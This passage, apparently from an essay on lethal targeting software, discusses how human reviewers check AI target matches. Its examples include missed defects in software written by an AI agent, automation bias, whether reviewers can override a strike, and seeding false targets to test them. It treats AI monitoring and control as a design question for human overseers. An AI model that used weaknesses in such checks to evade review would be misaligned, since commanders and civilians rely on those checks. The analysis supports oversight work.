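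Reviewers must then look for evidence that the software is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent as it wrote software. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. The officers who reportedly checked only that a target was male made a similar mistake. A better reviewer would ask what else could explain the software's match, such as the man's phone having belonged to someone else a month earlier.

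Finally, a reviewer who finds an error has to be able to stop the strike. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override the system. The experiments provide little evidence about the decision to override, since participants had no commander waiting for more targets. Kahn and colleagues warn that if an army's procedures have staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even when no individual shows automation bias. An officer who has to justify every refusal but no approvals will soon learn that approving is easier.

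An army could test whether its reviewers have this power and use it by inserting known false targets into the queue. This would give a clearer answer than counting refusals, because a low count could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. An army whose reviewers caught 80 of 100 false targets would have some evidence for its claim of human control.

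The check that the press described could meet these conditions when a munition has a video link and its target is not about to attack anyone. In missile defence, it would usually be a formality. Under the Geneva drafts, a commander would make the legal assessment before the weapon has found its target, and so would have to foresee which civilian objects might match the target profile. None of these experiments tested how well people do that.
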